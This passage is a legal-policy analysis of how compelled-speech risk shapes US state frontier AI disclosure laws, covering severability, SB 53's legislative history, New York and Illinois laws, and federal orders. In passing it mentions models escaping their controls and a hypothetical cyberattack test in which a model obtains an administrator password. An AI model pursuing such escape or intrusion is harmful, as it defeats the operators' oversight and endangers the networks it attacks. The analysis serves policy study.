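> The legislature finds that hospitals, utilities and other buyers give AI models access to their networks, that test results can help buyers decide how much access to allow, and that some developers have released models without publishing such results.

These findings answer the objections that the harm is hypothetical and that the state is merely curious, but only if the legislature has evidence for them. It should drop the claim about unpublished results if it can't name examples. In *Sanchez*, California lost its argument about misleading climate claims because the record did not support it. The confidential assessments can't help buyers, so they need a separate finding, perhaps that the department uses them to prepare emergency services.

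The rest of the legislative record also matters. Judge Bernal discounted the remark about biased data because it came from a supporter of the training-data bill, but a similar remark by the bill's author could have been harder to dismiss.

The published part of the redraft would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. The confidential assessment has perhaps an even chance, which is a reason to draft the law so that the rest can still operate if a court strikes the assessment down.

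### Severability as a drafting tool

When a court strikes down one part of a law, how much else the state loses depends on severability. In *Sanchez*, the trial judge must still decide whether the Scope 1 and 2 duties can stand without Scope 3. WilmerHale calls this "the most consequential open question in the case".

A state's lawyers should raise severability in their first response to a challenge, because a state that waits can lose a whole reporting duty over one item. This happened to Oregon's drug-price law, which had twelve lettered items in its reporting duty. PhRMA's motion for judgment attacked only the item on the factors behind a price increase. After the trial judge ruled against that item, Oregon asked him to sever it and leave the others in force. Koh explains that he refused because the state had not raised severability when it opposed the motion. He declared the whole duty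 unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit later reversed him on other grounds, and even Judge Bea, who dissented, would have kept five of the items.

State law determines whether part of a state statute is severable. California courts ask whether the valid part is grammatically, functionally and volitionally separate. This means the remaining text must make sense without the removed words, the remaining duties must work on their own, and the legislature must have been willing to enact them alone. A severability clause is good evidence of what the legislature wanted, but it can't separate duties that depend on one another.

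A drafter can apply this test line by line. The redraft should put the test facts and the confidential assessment in different sections, each with its own purpose and penalty. The section on test facts shouldn't refer to "the assessment required above", because that phrase would mean nothing if a court struck down the assessment requirement. Incident reports should be due even if no framework exists.

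Nearly every risk-reporting duty in SB 53 depends on the state's definition of catastrophic risk. A court that objected only to making developers publish opinions about that risk could remove the risk summaries and keep the incident reports. But if it objected to the definition itself, it could strike down most of the duties, despite the severability clause. A law could reduce that danger by defining incidents as specific events, such as the theft of model weights, and defining tests by specific tasks, such as taking control of a network.

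A company might also find it easier to challenge a risk assessment that is a separate duty than one included in a long list, since NetChoice did better against a single reporting requirement than against a whole act. The state would usually be wise to accept that risk, because a successful challenge would remove only the assessment.

Each remaining duty also has to be useful without the others. After *X Corp.*, California's social media law no longer requires the reports that the legislature cared about most. A frontier AI law would remain more useful than that if it lost its published risk assessments but kept test facts and incident reports. Buyers could still see what a model did in a test, and regulators would still learn when a model escaped its controls.

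## How does the risk of lawsuits shape what developers are asked to measure?

There is little direct evidence that fear of a First Amendment lawsuit shaped the three frontier laws. Legislators cut many reporting duties from California's bill, but the recorded reasons are mostly industry objections about burden, security and trade secrets. The legal risk probably matters more for future laws, because lawyers now advise legislators to ask developers for facts. If legislators followed that advice, the public would get more test counts and fewer expert judgments about what the counts mean.

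### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, mostly regulated conduct. It would have required a developer to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor. It would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 raised the First Amendment in 2024. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that programming language is protected speech and that the bill would impose a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. It also warned that the bill would "require costly defense in court". *California's SB 1047 moves closer to changing the AI landscape*, from the think tank AEI, also predicted a First Amendment problem. The prospect of a lawsuit was therefore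 part of the lobbying, but a prior-restraint claim concerns limits on releasing a model, not forced reports.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and was not based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then convened an expert working group, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

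The move from conduct rules to disclosure rules therefore has a political explanation, and it also made the state more vulnerable to compelled-speech claims. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, which does not compel speech. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would instead have required them to disclose whether they could. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that SB 53 also differs in not making developers liable for what others do with their models.

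SB 53 began without any reporting duties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) shows that in April 2025 the bill contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and that the committee had received no timely opposition. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, added the reporting duties that summer. His office said in a press release that the aim was to turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and create a level playing field.

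The July version of SB 53 would have required much more than the law now does. The table compares the July proposals, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), with the September text that the committee analyzed shortly before Newsom signed the bill. The last column is an interpretation.

| Subject | July 2025 proposal | September 2025 text | Did the July version compel an opinion? |
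|---|---|---|---|
| Link between evidence and result | Publish why the evidence supports the stated result | Dropped | Yes |
| Decision to release a model | Publish the reasoning and the limits of the assessments | Dropped | Yes |
| Repeatability | Describe how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Dropped | Partly |
| Outside evaluators | Publish their access, their independence and any constraints on them | Publish the extent of their involvement | Mostly no |
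| Capability thresholds | Publish whether the model reached one, and tell the attorney general the first time | No separate duty | Not if the threshold is a number |
| Risks from internal use | Publish the assessments | Send summaries to the state in confidence | Yes |
| Audits | Yearly from 2030 | Dropped | Yes, the auditor's |

The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and its September analysis doesn't cite the First Amendment as a reason for any of the cuts. Opponents gave other reasons in their letters. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology groups compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. They asked the state to accept existing model cards and require only "a high-level summary of evaluations". The law requires developers to summarize their risk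 assessments, which is fairly close to that request.

The cuts also suggest that compelled opinion was not the California legislature's main worry. It removed some requirements to disclose facts and some to disclose judgments, whereas a legislature trying to avoid compelled opinion would have removed the judgments and kept the facts. For example, it dropped the duty to publish how long an outside evaluator had access to a model, which is a plain fact. The law still requires developers to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and justify any material change to their safety frameworks, and these requirements are among the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

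Constitutional advice may still have influenced the bill, since lawyers can give it privately and other committees reviewed the text. Legislative staff knew about the problem. Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns* quotes a California committee analysis that called *X Corp.*, the ruling on social media reports, "particularly instructive".

### New York and Illinois

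The most direct First Amendment objection came in New York, where the trade association NetChoice asked Governor Kathy Hochul on June 17, 2025, to veto the RAISE Act. Hedger (2025), in *New York Senate Bill S6953B*, made the free speech argument as the last of five. He wrote that a duty to describe methods to "reduce the risk of critical harm" compels speech, just as California's required reports on risks to children did in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

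Hochul signed the act after the legislature agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), her stated reason for the changes was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Morrison Foerster observes that the changes left the act's core transparency requirements "largely intact", and developers must still describe how they reduce catastrophic risk. If Hochul was worried about NetChoice's First Amendment argument, the amendments did little to answer it.

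In Illinois, the dispute was mainly about audits. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the state's emergency management agency, an advocacy group, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had a part in the amendments to SB 315, which clarified who could audit a developer and what the audit should cover. TechNet, a trade group, still objected that private companies would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. CCIA, a computer industry association, argued in *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) that the state should first find out whether credible auditors existed and what standards they would apply.

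NetChoice opposed the Illinois bill too. In May testimony titled *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) complained that the bill never defined an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and asked whether a 0.1% or 0.01% chance would be reasonable. Bos did not mention the First Amendment in that testimony or in a June veto request, although NetChoice had raised it in New York a year earlier.

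Companies that complain about vagueness want to know exactly what they must do, so they will prefer a fixed test to a duty to assess "risk". A state lawyer worried about a First Amendment challenge to compelled opinions will also prefer a fixed test. It is therefore hard to infer a legislature's motive from the text of a law alone.

### Federal pressure on state disclosure laws

The federal government has raised the First Amendment more openly. On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order lists interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations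 as possible grounds, and also covers any law that is "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment.

A separate instruction in the order addresses compelled disclosure. It gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified any that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The order also required the department to make states with laws identified as onerous ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. A state could therefore lose money over a disclosure law before any court had ruled on it.

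The order criticizes Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but does not name SB 53 or any other frontier safety law. It also doesn't oppose mandatory reports in principle. It directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. That standard would raise the same compelled-speech questions, because the First Amendment binds the federal government too.

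The order came too late to influence SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September. It did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act eight days later, or the governor of Illinois from signing SB 315 the following July. It may have discouraged legislators in other states, but that effect would be hard to detect because committees don't analyze bills that nobody introduces.

A second order, from June 2026, avoids the compelled-speech problem. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* describes a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to frontier models. The order also rules out mandatory licensing. Officials with access could measure a model themselves instead of relying on the company's account, but a developer that expects a bad result can decline to give them access.

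The risk of a lawsuit has also been a drafting problem in Congress. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on a summer draft of the FRONTIER Act, pointed out that nothing tied the bill's override of state laws to its federal reporting duties. If a court struck down those duties, the override would remain, and neither federal nor state law would require reports. The commentary suggested adding a sentence to link the two provisions. The sponsors have since revised the bill.

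### What a count can miss

The advice legislators now receive is the clearest sign that litigation affects measurement. Sokhansanj and Arnold recommend requiring facts rather than judgments, and suggest connecting each disclosure to a product and how people use it. They also warn that if a badly designed law loses in court, it can set a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend. Lawsuits can also disrupt laws that survive. Benjamin Rashkovich, a lawyer who supports California in the training-data case, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably".

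A legislature that follows this advice will prefer fixed tests, counts and dated events. It will avoid asking for estimates of likelihood, forecasts, or safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Evaluators rely on all three because a score is usually hard to interpret on its own.

Suppose the developer updates its model and repeats the cyberattack test. The old version reached the protected server in six of ten attempts, and the new one reaches it in only two. The developer's security staff read the logs and find that in five of the eight failures, the model had already obtained an administrator's password when the testing software crashed. They consider the new version more dangerous because they think it would probably have succeeded in seven attempts if the software had worked. If the law required only the counts, readers would conclude that the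 update made the model less dangerous. Requiring the developer's assessment would correct that impression, but it would compel the developer to state an opinion.

Forecasts are harder to replace with facts. The committee quoted Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which said the model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks and that revised versions might reach the critical level within months. An OpenAI system card from April 2025 described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A purely factual report could say that neither company's models had reached its higher threshold, but it would leave out the warning that the next ones might, which is probably what a public health agency would most want to know.

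Google's critical level also shows why useful thresholds often involve judgment. A model reaches it by cutting the money or other resources needed for high-impact cyberattacks by at least 90%. Test results don't show this reduction directly, so evaluators have to estimate what an attack would require with and without the model. A threshold based on a test score is easier to defend, but it is a weaker measure of what criminals could do.

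The trade groups that wanted SB 53 to be less burdensome also wanted it to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Marginal risk is reasonable to measure, but it too depends on a comparison with a world without the model. A randomized trial can express that comparison in counts, as the 2026 biology trial did, but developers could hardly run an eight-week trial before every release.

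California came close to requiring something like a safety case. The working group had recommended transparency about safety cases so that people could see how developers justify their decisions. According to a supporters' letter that the committee reprinted, this recommendation was the basis for the July provision on a developer's reasons for releasing a model. The final law omits that provision. Readers would have learned more about a developer's thinking from it than from almost anything in the final law, but it would also have been one of the easiest parts to challenge in court.

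### When developers choose the tests

SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so the state can argue that it isn't imposing its own view of AI, but the reports are hard to compare. The committee acknowledged that the voluntary model cards of 2025 "vary widely in detail and depth", which can create a false impression that some models are safer than others. That remark doesn't show how good the mandatory reports are, but the law set no common standard for them.

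A state could require every developer to run and publish the same test. Readers could compare the results, but developers would have a stronger argument that the state was making them present its preferred measure of danger. Developers could also train their models with the test in mind. And a test written into a statute could become outdated within a year. Models first took over one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks in spring 2026, and were beating a much harder one by December. If a legislature had chosen the earlier network as its test, all the leading models would probably now get near-perfect scores.

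As a compromise, the July version of SB 53 would have had developers publish their own thresholds and whether each model had reached them. The committee reasoned that outside experts could then check the companies' reports by testing the models against the same thresholds. Two companies' results still wouldn't be directly comparable, but readers could see whether each company had met its own standard, and the state wouldn't have to define danger.

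Developers also have a legal reason to keep their published methods vague, since California can penalize them for departing from their own frameworks. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of ten attempts of 200 steps each. In July, the trade groups raised a related but more sympathetic objection, arguing that a developer should not have to keep using a published technique after a better one becomes available. The final law partly addresses this concern by letting developers update their frameworks.

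### Whether factual reports could improve testing

A preference for facts over opinions could also improve measurement. A reader who sees only "the risk is low" can't tell whether the developer made one attempt or a hundred. If a law requires developers to disclose the number of attempts, the tools and the time limit, readers can spot a weak test. Other researchers can also repeat the test on a released model and try to improve the test. The working group made a related argument from the history of tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. A duty to publish results, whatever the company thinks of them, is meant to prevent that kind of concealment.

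More detailed facts can also partly replace judgment. In the example of the updated model, the state could require the developer to report how each attempt ended. The developer would then report that the software crashed in five attempts after the model had obtained the password. Most specialists would draw the same conclusion as the developer's staff, and the law wouldn't have compelled anyone to state it.

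This argument is persuasive for a law that requires developers to report their methods as well as their scores. It is weaker for SB 53, which does not require them to report the conditions of each test. The bill dropped the duty to say whether outsiders could reproduce an assessment, along with the duties to give reasons. California therefore requires fewer judgments than the July version did, without getting more comparable facts. Factual reports are also a poor substitute for forecasts, though a developer can still publish a forecast voluntarily, as Google and OpenAI did.

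### What developers and trade groups have said

Two of the largest developers have supported these laws. Anthropic wrote to California legislators that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It warned that without the law, competition could give companies growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill, according to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Either company could still sue, but its endorsement would make it an awkward plaintiff. xAI, which is already challenging California's training-data law, would not have that problem.

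A trade association could also sue on behalf of companies that prefer not to sue in their own names. NetChoice has the most experience with such cases, and its letter to Hochul already outlines a compelled-speech claim but does not threaten a lawsuit. Chamber of Progress had called SB 1047 constitutionally questionable. The following year it attacked the "forced transparency" in SB 53, but its letter based the objections on competition, security and vague definitions.

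A group that leaves free speech out of its letter may still raise it in court. Lobbyists choose arguments that might persuade a governor or a committee, and a group can challenge a law on grounds it never mentioned while the bill was pending. But if the California Chamber of Commerce or TechNet sued over SB 53, the state could use their letters as evidence that they had asked for a high-level summary of evaluations. The groups would answer that they were trying to limit a duty they had not wanted at all.
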